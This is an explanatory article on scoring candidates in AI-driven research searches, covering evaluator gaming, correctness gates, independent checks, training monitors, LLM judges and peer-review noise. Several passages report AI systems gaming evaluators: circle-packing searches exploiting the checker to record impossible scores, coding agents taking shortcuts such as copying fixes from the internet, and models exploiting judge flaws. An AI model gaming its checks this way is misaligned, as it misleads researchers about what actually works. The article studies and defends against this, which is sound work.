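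A known good solution should also pass, because otherwise an evaluator that rejects everything would look safe. When the Qwen team built their training tasks, they required each set of tests to fail on the faulty software and pass on the repaired version.

These checks cover only the failures someone has thought of. Bäuerle and colleagues added a language model that, before the search starts, compares each new experiment with a list of known gaming patterns. Participants found it helpful, but gaming remained common during the searches, and there is limited evidence of how well the model works.

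A short trial search can reveal failures nobody anticipated. The mathematicians often launched an exploratory experiment, watched how it developed and restarted it with a corrected set-up. According to one participant's record, a series of short experiments preceded the runs that lasted several days. After each correction, the researcher should rescore the stored candidates with the new evaluator, because candidates derived from one that gamed the old evaluator may use the same exploit.

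### Correctness as a gate

When correctness is only one part of the score, a candidate can make up for errors by doing well on the other parts. Suppose a program's score is its speed-up minus one point for every per cent of wrong answers. A program that does no work and is always wrong loses 100 points, but it may run 1,000 times faster and so score 900. A larger penalty only raises the speed-up such a program needs to score well.

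A pass-or-fail gate prevents this trade because the evaluator checks correctness first and scores speed only for programs that pass. Janus likewise uses one number for quality and a separate mark for validity.

A strict gate can make the search harder, because a candidate that is nearly correct gets no credit. One of the mathematicians wanted partial scores for this reason, but noted that in such a problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The solution is to use a score with penalties, which can guide the search, and a separate record of the best result that includes only candidates that pass the gate. For the hexagons, Georgiev and colleagues could choose a penalty that ensured overlaps would not improve the score, but most problems offer no such guarantee.

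### Checking the winners

An independent evaluator can show how much of a gain in score is real. It should share as little as possible with the original evaluator, whether code, test cases or a simulator. If the target is physical, the independent evaluator could be a measurement. Its scores should not feed back into the search, because the search could then game both evaluators.

Comparing the two evaluators also separates gaming from luck. Suppose the starting program averages 2.0 on the search evaluator and 1.8 on the independent one. The winner first scores 10.0, but averages 9.2 on repeat runs of the search evaluator and 6.5 on the independent one. Luck accounts for 0.8 of the winner's first score. The evaluators' averages for the winner differ by 2.7, compared with 0.2 for the starting program, so the search has added 2.5 points of systematic error. The apparent gain was 8.0 points,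 but the real gain is 4.7 if the independent evaluator is accurate. The 2.5 points may understate gameability, since a longer search might find a larger error.

Some scores are suspect before anyone tries to reproduce them. Ishibashi and colleagues used the standard problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best packings reach about 2.636, but without the inspector, the stronger model's searches recorded scores above 10 billion.

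A short calculation shows that no packing can come close to this. The circles do not overlap, so their total area is at most 1, and the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 are equal, so it is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. An evaluator can reject any higher score automatically.

Few problems have such a simple limit. Without one, a large jump in score is a reason to investigate a candidate but not to reject it. Dharna and colleagues describe a match in which the program AlphaGo played a move so unusual that some Go players thought its operator had made a mistake, but the move turned out to be excellent. They also mention automated proposals for physics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. A sensible rule is to keep a suspect candidate but not let it become a parent until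 someone has checked it.

Gaming can also build up gradually, as it did with the protein, so the researcher should read the top candidates even if no score stands out. If one candidate in a thousand is gamed, a random sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. The 50 highest-scoring candidates are far more likely to include one, because gaming raises a candidate's rank.

Programs of a thousand lines or more take a long time to read. The mathematicians mostly looked at what the programs had produced, such as the points of an arrangement or a picture of it. This is a quick way to notice a meaningless result. It would be less useful for CloudCast, where the fault lay in how the program made its plan, so someone needs to read the code too.

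### A monitor during training

The strongest evidence that a defence can work comes from the Qwen team. They added a monitor that checked the agent's commands, network access, edits and final fix for signs of shortcuts, such as retrieving the original fix from the internet. Training penalised the attempts it flagged. The team also reviewed samples of new attempts throughout training and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

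The table compares the results of agents trained with and without the monitor, averaged over three benchmarks of software faults. The first row is the sum of the next two.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passed and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Flagged, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

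The share of gamed solutions fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share that passed without a flag rose by 20 points. The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so someone who looked only at test results would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor.

However, the monitor used to train the agents also produced the flags in the table. If the agents learned shortcuts that the monitor did not recognise, the second row counts those as successes. Gaming may therefore have fallen less than the table suggests. Testing the final agents with a different monitor, or having people read a sample of unflagged fixes, would give a better estimate.

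The result also applies only partly to discovery. The penalty changed the language model, whereas a search loop usually leaves the model unchanged and can only reject its candidates. Some flagged solutions might not count as gaming in a discovery loop. For example, a fix copied from the internet misrepresents the agent's ability, but it can be correct, which is enough for a researcher who only wants working software.

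### A separate inspector

Vesper's defence was designed for a search loop. After the evaluator scores a candidate, another agent, the inspector, reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates flagged as exploits cannot become parents. In the circle-packing runs with the inspector, the best recorded scores were between 2.612 and 2.636, all of which are possible.

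The inspector did not lead to better packings, although Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it helped the stronger model. After they excluded scores above 3, that model's best valid score was 2.63599 in both set-ups without inspection. With inspection, it was 2.63599 in one set-up and 2.63110 in the other. Inspection also used part of the token budget, so the searches produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

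A limit of 3 would have removed the impossible scores with almost no downside. The inspector's added value depends on how many gamed candidates score below that limit, but the reported results don't include this number. The experiment also didn't measure how often the inspector was wrong. It may have flagged some legitimate candidates. It may also have missed some exploits, especially because it used the cheaper model to check the stronger model's work. A researcher could measure both kinds of error by giving the inspector a mix of legitimate and deliberately gamed programs.

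### When an exact evaluator can be gamed

A search can still game an exact evaluator if the claim being checked differs from the target, as with a multiplication count or a mistranslated conjecture. Georgiev and colleagues also found that searches sometimes gravitated towards stable but trivial solutions. The evaluator can score all these candidates correctly while the search makes no useful progress.

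The checking software can fail as well. The rules for packing circles are exact, yet some candidates scored more than 10 billion. An evaluator is exact only if its program follows the written rules whatever the candidate gives it.

Gaming cannot produce a false result when the claim being checked is the research target, the check is complete, and the candidate reaches the check as plain data that can no longer change. The 593 spheres meet these conditions if the target is a better lower bound. Even if the program that found them exploited weaknesses in the evaluator during the search, the result is a list of whole-number points. Anyone can compute the distances between them with their own code on another computer, where the original program cannot affect the answer.

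A claim about speed cannot meet the same conditions, because the evaluator has to measure the candidate while it runs, and the result depends on the machine and the inputs. A researcher searching for a faster kernel therefore needs the whole test procedure. For the spheres, a final check with independent code is enough to protect the result, so gaming during the search can only waste computing time.

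## Scoring research that only a judge can assess

Someone has to read a research plan and judge it, because no program can check it the way independent code can check 593 spheres. That judgment usually combines four criteria. *Correctness* is whether the claims are true and follow from the evidence. *Novelty* is whether the work differs from earlier work. *Importance* is how much the result would matter to others. *Promise* is the chance that a plan would succeed if carried out.

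| Part of quality | What a researcher can measure now | What only later events can show | What remains opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the code reruns, the proof passes a checker and the conclusions match the data | Whether other groups get the same result | How serious a flaw is |
| Novelty | Whether a literature search finds the same idea | Whether someone points to an earlier source | How different an idea must be to count as new |
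| Importance | Very little | Citations and practical use | Whether the question was worth asking |
| Promise | The result of a small pilot experiment | The result of the full project | The odds before anyone tries |

Two judges can agree on every strength and flaw of a paper and still give it different scores if one cares more about rigour and the other about originality. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between reviewers. They recommend that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the organisers combine the scores by an agreed rule.

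The four properties of an evaluator apply to judges too. Without an agreed standard, a high score shows only that a particular judge liked the work. Judging mostly takes expert time. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid reviewers $50 for each review of a short paper, and a review took 52.5 minutes on average. At that rate, 1,000 hours of expert time cover about 1,140 reviews, or 270 papers with the study's average of 4.2 reviews each. Scores are noisy because judges disagree. Judges can also be gamed, because clear prose or an impressive-sounding plan may raise a score without making the research better.

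### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often its reviewers disagree. In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, had two committees independently review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. The committees reached different decisions on 43 (26 per cent) of the 166 papers that completed the process.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They duplicated a random tenth of the papers and gave each copy its own committee of reviewers and an area chair, who recommends the decision. The committees did not know about the duplicates. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1 per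 cent. In both years, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

Some of these disagreements were close calls, and the 2021 figure falls to 16.0 per cent if decisions that an area chair marked as borderline count as agreeing with the neighbouring category. But the committees agreed much less about which papers were best. The committees for one set of copies chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and those for the other set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A search loop keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so it relies on judges to pick out the best ones, which is where they agree least.

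Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from personal opinion, so a single review has a reliability of 0.50.

If personal opinions were independent, averaging three reviews would raise reliability to 0.75, and the average scores of two committees would correlate at about that level. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, possibly because reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and come to share each other's errors. In 2021 the correlation between committees rose only from 0.58 to 0.59 during the discussion, so discussion may bring reviewers on one committee closer to each other but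 not to the other committee's reviewers. Adding reviewers who confer may therefore reduce noise less than the formula predicts.

Agreement between judges would not prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both selected papers by their number of references. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they compared the papers' scores with their citation counts. The correlation was 0.05 for accepted papers, which could be chance, and 0.22 for the rejected papers they could trace. Accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation, and citations are only a proxy for importance. Even so, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

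Reviewers also rated their own confidence, which correlated with citations more strongly (0.25) than their quality scores did. The question was about the reviewer's expertise, but the two committees' confidence ratings correlated at 0.39, so something about the papers must have affected them. Cortes and Lawrence think clear writing made reviewers more confident, though this would not prove that good writing can hide weak research.

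### From proposal to finished project

A proposal's promise is especially hard to judge because the best evidence does not exist until someone does the work. Si and colleagues gathered that evidence, starting from an earlier study in which experts had scored proposals for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers had written some of the proposals, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the others.

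They randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers working in the same area, who had three months to carry them out and write a short paper. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Each idea took about 100 hours of work and cost around $2,600 in pay. 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

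| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. With only 43 ideas, the differences between the finished projects could be due to chance. However, the AI ideas lost more points than the human ones between the two stages, and this difference was statistically significant on all four measures.

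More reviewers at the proposal stage would probably not have prevented this. Random disagreement largely averages out over 24 ideas, but expected effectiveness was still 1.9 points too high. In the score equation, this is systematic error, because every reviewer lacked the same information. Many assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

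Some AI proposals were appealing partly because they included work that nobody ended up doing. One included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who executed it used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the project for this. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions, so inflated plans explain only a small part of the drop.

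The proposal scores were also poor predictors of the final scores. The correlation was weak in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas it was moderately negative. Noise in both sets of scores would weaken any correlation, and the sample is small. The size of the drop may not apply elsewhere, because all the ideas concerned prompting and newer models may write more realistic proposals. But a reviewer who scores an idea before anyone has tried it still lacks the most useful information, which is the result of trying it.

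### Language models as judges

Using a language model costs far less than an hour of an expert's time, so it is the obvious judge for a search loop. Recent comparisons of model and expert judgments have given mixed results, partly because the experts disagree with one another.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts and several language models score 50 research proposals. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56. The three best models' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which *IdeaScientist* presents as support for using models in place of experts. However, the average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's score, so correlations with it tend to be higher. If a third expert agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other, that expert's scores would correlate with their average at about 0.63. The models come close to 0.63, and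 with 50 proposals the difference could be due to chance.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports lower agreement on quality. People's ratings correlated with each other at 0.50, but the model's correlated with the average of three people at only 0.31. Given how well people agreed, a fourth person's ratings would have correlated with that average at about 0.61. The model did much better on novelty relative to a given set of papers, with a correlation of 0.68. On what the paper calls global novelty, the model reached 0.50, but people's ratings correlated with each other at only 0.14, so they shared little opinion for the model to match.

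A high agreement rate can therefore be less impressive than it looks. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a language model compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time. The experts agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the test used only ten pairs. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) tested a model that predicts citation impact, and the model matched people's choices in 46 of 60 cases. Both the model and the people were guessing, and their guesses were not checked against actual citations.

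The largest comparison is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. In it, 6,749 scientists with recent preprints rated hypotheses that language models had written from the background of the scientists' own papers. No language-model judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The judges gave nearly every hypothesis a score in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped.

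These judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Some of the disagreement may also come from the scientists' bias, since they preferred ideas that resembled their own work. They rated those ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true.

Novelty is the hardest quality to score. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers and had language models write five alternatives to each from the same background. Language-model judges tended to rate the best alternative as more novel than the real question, while experts preferred the real one. Taking the best of five favors the alternatives, but the experts also complained that many of the generated questions were narrow or tied to a single source. When the judges were asked about narrowness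 directly, their answers were in line with the experts' view. Asking a language model a specific question may therefore be more useful than asking it to rate novelty.

In *PRISM* (2026), a language model agreed with experts less on scoring novelty (0.33) than on identifying which aspect of a paper a review discusses (0.69), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models reviewing papers concentrated on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than experts did.

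Finished papers seem easier to judge, at least roughly. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) had three models review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. The conference had accepted a third of the papers as talks and a third as posters, and had rejected the rest. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human ratings distinguished talks from posters.

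This is less damning than it seems, because the human ratings had helped to decide which papers got talks, and the two sets of NeurIPS committees barely agreed on their top papers either. The models also used the scale differently, which is a more practical problem. The median rating for a rejected paper was 4 from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but 6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a pass mark chosen for one model will not suit another.

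A search loop also tries many candidates, which makes it more likely to find what a judge favours. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that small models trained with a language-model judge as their only reward could learn to exploit its flaws, but only on hard problems. Judges may also favour text from their own model family. *IdeaScientist* measured this bias and chose a main judge for which it was negligible. A researcher can similarly test whether presentation affects a judge's scores by having it score the same plan in plain and in polished prose.

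### Papers graded by the original authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. For each question, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model calls and access to graphics processors to produce a conference paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions exceptionally well, graded the results.

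The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly motivated experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and unclear writing. Both agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors', but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after weak tests on small datasets. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

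Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own language-model reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. But it listed the most serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside language-model reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. A judge can therefore reach the right overall verdict and still give a search little help in improving the work.

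Both papers were poor, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything. Testing this would require giving the reviewer good papers too, just as a test for gaming needs a known good solution. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Each assessment took days of expert time, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

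### What outsiders can check

Other researchers could check correctness more easily if developers released everything needed to repeat their systems' results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 runnable systems that automate parts of research. Developers released the code for 20 of them (83 per cent), but released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only nine (38 per cent). They reported some method of checking novelty for nine systems and disclosed how they had selected the results for 16. For the other eight, a reader cannot tell how many failed attempts preceded the reported success.

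The figures for released materials are more reliable than the figure for novelty checks. One person did the main classification from the full papers. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first 90 per cent of the time on released materials, but only 60 per cent of the time on novelty checks. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

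An idea that a panel rates as new may not turn out to be both new and true. One way to get closer to identifying ideas that do is to test them against papers published after a cut-off date, as the biomedical system BioDisco does. This can show that a system anticipated a later finding, but it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody has pursued yet.

Scoring ideas one at a time can also miss repetition. A thousand proposals may each differ from the existing literature and still be variations on a few templates. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the proposals with one another, for example by counting the distinct groups they form.

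### Learning a score from paired comparisons

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, but Google Cloud suggests a way to build one when an expert can compare two results by eye. The researcher generates pairs of candidates, asks an expert to pick the better one in each pair, fits a logistic regression to the choices, and uses the fitted model as the score.

Suppose the candidates are charts, and the researcher describes each with features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the number of overlapping labels and the share of empty space. The score is g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the model assumes that the expert prefers chart A to chart B with probability

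1 / (1 + e^(−(g(A) − g(B))))

The regression finds the weights that make the expert's actual choices most likely. If the weight for overlapping labels is −0.7, the expert has a 67 per cent chance of choosing a chart over an otherwise identical one with one more overlap.

Comparisons avoid the leniency problem because a strict judge and a generous one can make the same choice. Once the weights are fixed, the formula scores any number of charts almost instantly and gives the same chart the same score every time. Google Cloud recommends converting a rubric into a fixed function before scoring, warning that scoring candidates directly with a language model and a rubric is slow, noisy and quickly gamed.

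Like the protein predictor, the formula can fail on candidates unlike those used to fit it. In the chart example, a search could remove every label, which eliminates all overlaps but makes the chart useless. A gate that requires labels would prevent this, and the expert can compare new candidates as the search produces them. The formula also reflects one expert's taste and ignores anything the features do not describe.

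The expert time required depends on how long each comparison takes. If an expert needs 30 seconds to compare two charts, 200 comparisons take less than two hours. If the candidates are short papers that take 52.5 minutes each to review, 200 comparisons, each between two new papers, take 350 hours.

Bao and colleagues tested a more complex version of this approach on research ideas. They formed pairs of ideas from the scientists' ratings and trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to predict which idea in each pair a scientist had rated higher. In biology, it was right 69 per cent of the time on novelty, 62 per cent on feasibility and 67 per cent on the probability of being true. The best existing models of this kind performed close to chance.

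For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61 per cent of the time. This does not show that the trained model beats human reviewers, because judging full papers is a different task from predicting ratings of short hypotheses. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, a model that is right on 67 per cent of pairs produces scores that have a correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings. The scientist would then rate the model's top choice from 16 ideas about 0.9 standard deviations above average.

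That opinion includes the preference for familiar ideas, so a search that maximized the predicted probability of being true might drift towards what scientists in the field already believe. The test used a fixed set of ideas, so it doesn't show how the model would perform during a search that optimizes for its scores.

### Discarding only what is demonstrably wrong

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use language models only to remove bad work and let experts choose the good work. Their system, OSVerify, rejects a candidate only if it finds a specific error and confirms that the error is serious.

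A language model first looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in smaller and smaller parts of it. This produces many false alarms, so in a second step the model examines each proposed error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. Nie and colleagues expected this to be easier than judging a whole solution, because the model has a specific claim to check.

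The benefit depends on how rare valid solutions are. Let v be the share of candidates that are valid, a the share of invalid candidates that the screen rejects, and m the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. The number of expert reviews for each valid solution found is

1 + (1 − v)(1 − a) / (v(1 − m))

If one candidate in 100 is valid and nothing screens the candidates first, experts read 100 for each valid one. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, OSVerify rejected 58 per cent of invalid solutions while losing at most 5 per cent of valid ones, which would reduce the number experts read to about 45. The comparison method, which asks a language model for a verdict many times and counts the votes, rejected 36 per cent under the same limit, which would reduce it to about 68.

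On average across its tests, OSVerify left experts with 46 per cent fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did. Nie and colleagues also used it on 11 OpenAI preprints and report that it found mistakes in every one.

The main tests used mathematics problems with known solutions, so the researchers could choose a rejection threshold that met the 5 per cent limit. A new problem lacks known valid solutions, so someone first has to collect some and check that the screen keeps them. Even if it keeps all of 20 valid solutions, its true rejection rate for valid solutions could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that this rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 valid solutions with no rejections.

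The screen can also fail gradually in a search loop. Candidates survive if their errors are hard for the model to find, so later candidates may contain more of these errors. Experts should therefore review some survivors during the search as well as at the end. As with other cascades, they should also read a few rejected candidates.

The same rule could apply to novelty. The screen would discard an idea if a search found it in an earlier paper and a second check confirmed the match, but keep it if the search found nothing. There is rarely an error to confirm when judging importance or promise, so a screen should pass a correct but dull result and leave experts to decide whether it is worth pursuing.

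## Assigning a problem to a class, and moving it to a better one

A researcher who knows an evaluator's four properties can place the problem in one of four classes:

- *Exact and cheap*: the score settles the stated claim without error, and the budget covers thousands of evaluations.
- *Exact but slow*: the score settles the claim, but the budget covers fewer evaluations.
- *Noisy measurement*: a test, an experiment or a simulation estimates the quantity in the claim.
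- *Judgment*: a person or a language model scores the candidate by opinion.

The line between fast and slow evaluations depends on the compute budget. For 1,000 machine-hours, it is roughly 10 minutes per evaluation. Noisy measurements also vary in how long they take, but repeating them reduces the noise, so the useful figure is the total time needed to reach a given reliability.

A simulation with a fixed random seed or fixed recorded data is still a noisy measurement, even though it returns the same score every time.

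### The order of decisions

1. State the claim that a high score should support. The same candidates can fall into different classes for different claims.
2. If a judge's opinion decides the score, the class is judgment.
3. Otherwise, check whether the score settles the claim, as a certificate, a proof or a test of every possible input does. If it only estimates the answer, the class is noisy measurement.
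4. If the score settles the claim, time a complete evaluation and divide the budget by that time. The result separates exact and cheap from exact but slow.

The researcher marks gameability separately because it varies within a class. The mark is low if the candidate is plain data and the check is complete, as with the 593 spheres. It is medium if search can overfit to the particular tests, simulator or proxy. It is high if the candidate can also affect the scoring, as a kernel can by running alongside the timer or a proposal can by impressing the judge. After a trial search, the researcher can replace the mark with the fraction of the apparent gain that disappears under an independent evaluator.

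### Ten targets

Times marked with an asterisk are rough estimates. Liu and colleagues list the times for matrices, spheres, networks and batteries. The training time is the limit Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set for each method in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The classes and gameability marks follow from the rules above, and nobody has measured them.

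| Target | Claim that the score supports | Time for one evaluation | Class | Gameability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | This many products are enough | 0.7 milliseconds | Exact and cheap | Low |
| Kissing configurations | This many spheres fit | 0.62 seconds for 593 spheres | Exact and cheap | Low |
| Sorting by instruction count | The routine sorts every input with this many instructions | Under a second* | Exact and cheap | Low |
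| Formal proofs | The formal statement is true | Seconds to minutes* | Exact and cheap | Low |
| Data-centre scheduling | The rule would have wasted less capacity on past workloads | Minutes* | Noisy measurement | Medium |
| GPU kernels | The kernel is faster on the tested chip and inputs | Seconds to minutes* | Noisy measurement | High |
| Training recipes | The trained model does better on these benchmarks | About 30 minutes, plus testing | Noisy measurement | Medium |
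| Network protocols | Simulated traffic arrives sooner | 11 to 27 hours | Noisy measurement | Medium |
| Batteries | Cells age less over the first 100 cycles | About 4 days | Noisy measurement | Medium |
| Research proposals | The judges like the proposal | Under an hour of expert time* | Judgment | High |

The first row covers a finished matrix scheme. When the candidate is instead a program that searches for schemes, one evaluation can take 100 compute-hours, so the problem becomes exact but slow. The program's score is slightly noisy because its searches start from random points, but any scheme it finds is still exact.

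The four low marks apply only to the claims in the table, which may differ from the target.

### Sorting routines with two scores

AlphaDev, a system from Google DeepMind, searched for routines that sort a few numbers. Programs that sort long lists call such routines many times. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats the search as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. The reward combined correctness on test inputs with either the length of the routine or its measured running time.

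Scoring a sorting routine by length is exact and takes little compute. A routine that only compares and moves numbers treats all inputs in the same order alike, so a complete test of correctness needs only one input for each possible order. Counting ties, there are 13 orders of three numbers and 541 of five. AlphaDev's routines had 17 instructions for three numbers, 28 for four and 42 for five, compared with 18, 28 and 46 for the best human ones.

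The standard routine for three numbers, A, B and C, first puts B and C in order and later finds the smallest of all three. The saving comes from comparing only A with B in that later step, since B is already no larger than C.

These routines have no branches, so the processor executes every instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues found that length and running time were highly correlated. Routines that accept inputs of different lengths do branch. The human-written version for up to four numbers contains separate code for two, three and four, and jumps to the part it needs. Merging those parts greatly shortens the program, but the processor may still execute nearly as many instructions for each input as before.

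The table compares AlphaDev's results with the human routines on four branching tasks. The last task, VarInt, decodes whole numbers stored in a compact format. AlphaDev optimised length and time in separate runs, so the two reductions in each row may come from different programs.

| Task | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Reduction in length | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
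| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 | 36% | 4% |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 | 44% | 5% |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 | 45% | 6% |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 13% | 67% |

Scoring programs by running time puts the problem in the noisy-measurement class. Mankowitz and colleagues timed each program many times, on 10,000 random inputs each time, and used the fifth percentile of those timings as the score because interruptions can only slow a program down. They used ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison.

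Timing every program would have made the search slow, so AlphaDev learned to predict running times and measured them for fewer than one program in 50,000. A more conventional random search of as many as 31 trillion programs could not use running time. It minimised program length instead, and the researchers timed its correct programs afterwards. On the branching tasks, AlphaDev found faster programs than the random search did, even when the random search started from a nearly optimal program.

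The length score is also limited because the minimum length depends on which programs are allowed. Mankowitz and colleagues said that no program for sorting three numbers could be shorter than 17 instructions, after enumerating about 10³² programs over more than three days. Within weeks, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program that uses a lookup table and no branches. The 14-instruction program compares a number directly with one in memory, which AlphaDev's rules did not allow. The enumeration may therefore have been correct only for a narrower set of programs than the claim covered.

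Neri also wrote a simple routine that newer compilers translate into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. AlphaDev's routine was slower in all six comparisons on different compilers and processors, taking 1.06 to 1.29 times as long, though six is a small sample. Although length correlates strongly with running time over many programs, the shorter of two similar programs can evidently be slower.

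When Mankowitz and colleagues added AlphaDev's routines to a widely used C++ library, they chose a 43-instruction routine for sorting five numbers over the 42-instruction one because it led to faster C++ code. A researcher who wants speed should therefore classify the problem as one scored by a noisy measurement. For code without branches, the instruction count can still serve as a quick first check.

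### A scheduler scored on past workloads

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres reduces stranded capacity. For example, if a machine runs out of memory, its free processors are stranded because no further job can use them. The search started from the rule that Google already used. Each rule gives a priority to every machine suitable for a job, and the job goes to the machine with the highest priority.

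Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that Novikov and colleagues report is

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c = m. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use equal shares of the free processors and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.25, so its priority is −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125, so its priority is about −4.9. Choosing the second machine would leave it with 56 gigabytes of free memory but only 2 free processors.

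The evaluator replayed past workloads in a simulator. The score could exactly measure how much capacity a rule would have stranded in those simulated workloads. But Google wanted a rule for future workloads, and a different set of past ones would have given a different score, so the problem belongs in the noisy measurement class.

Gameability is medium because a rule could exploit features of the simulator or of the chosen workloads. But the rule could only rank machines that the scheduler had already found could run the job, so it could not gain by making an impossible assignment. A formula with two inputs has little room to memorise past workloads, and engineers can read it. The test on newer workloads would also have exposed a rule that fitted only the old ones.

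Novikov and colleagues say that the average gain of 0.7 per cent across Google's machines confirmed the simulator's results, but they give neither the simulated gain nor an error range for the real one. They also don't describe how they separated the rule's effect from changes in the workloads. The measurement is good evidence that the rule helped in practice, but weaker evidence of how accurately the simulator would predict the gain from another rule.

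### Three other ways to classify evaluators

Google Cloud classifies problems by how the evaluator produces the score. The four methods are direct calculation from the candidate's output, performance tests, repeatable simulations or proxies, and tests of a trained model on held-out data. A problem is "not yet ready" if all four methods would need a person to supply the score, in which case the researcher has to build a proxy or simulation first.

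"Not yet ready" roughly matches the judgment class, but the four methods fit the other classes less well. For example, direct calculation includes both counting spheres, which settles how many fit, and applying a business formula for costs, which may leave out some real costs. Google Cloud also asks for a score that is the same every time. Fixed seeds provide this, but a noisy measurement is still inexact.

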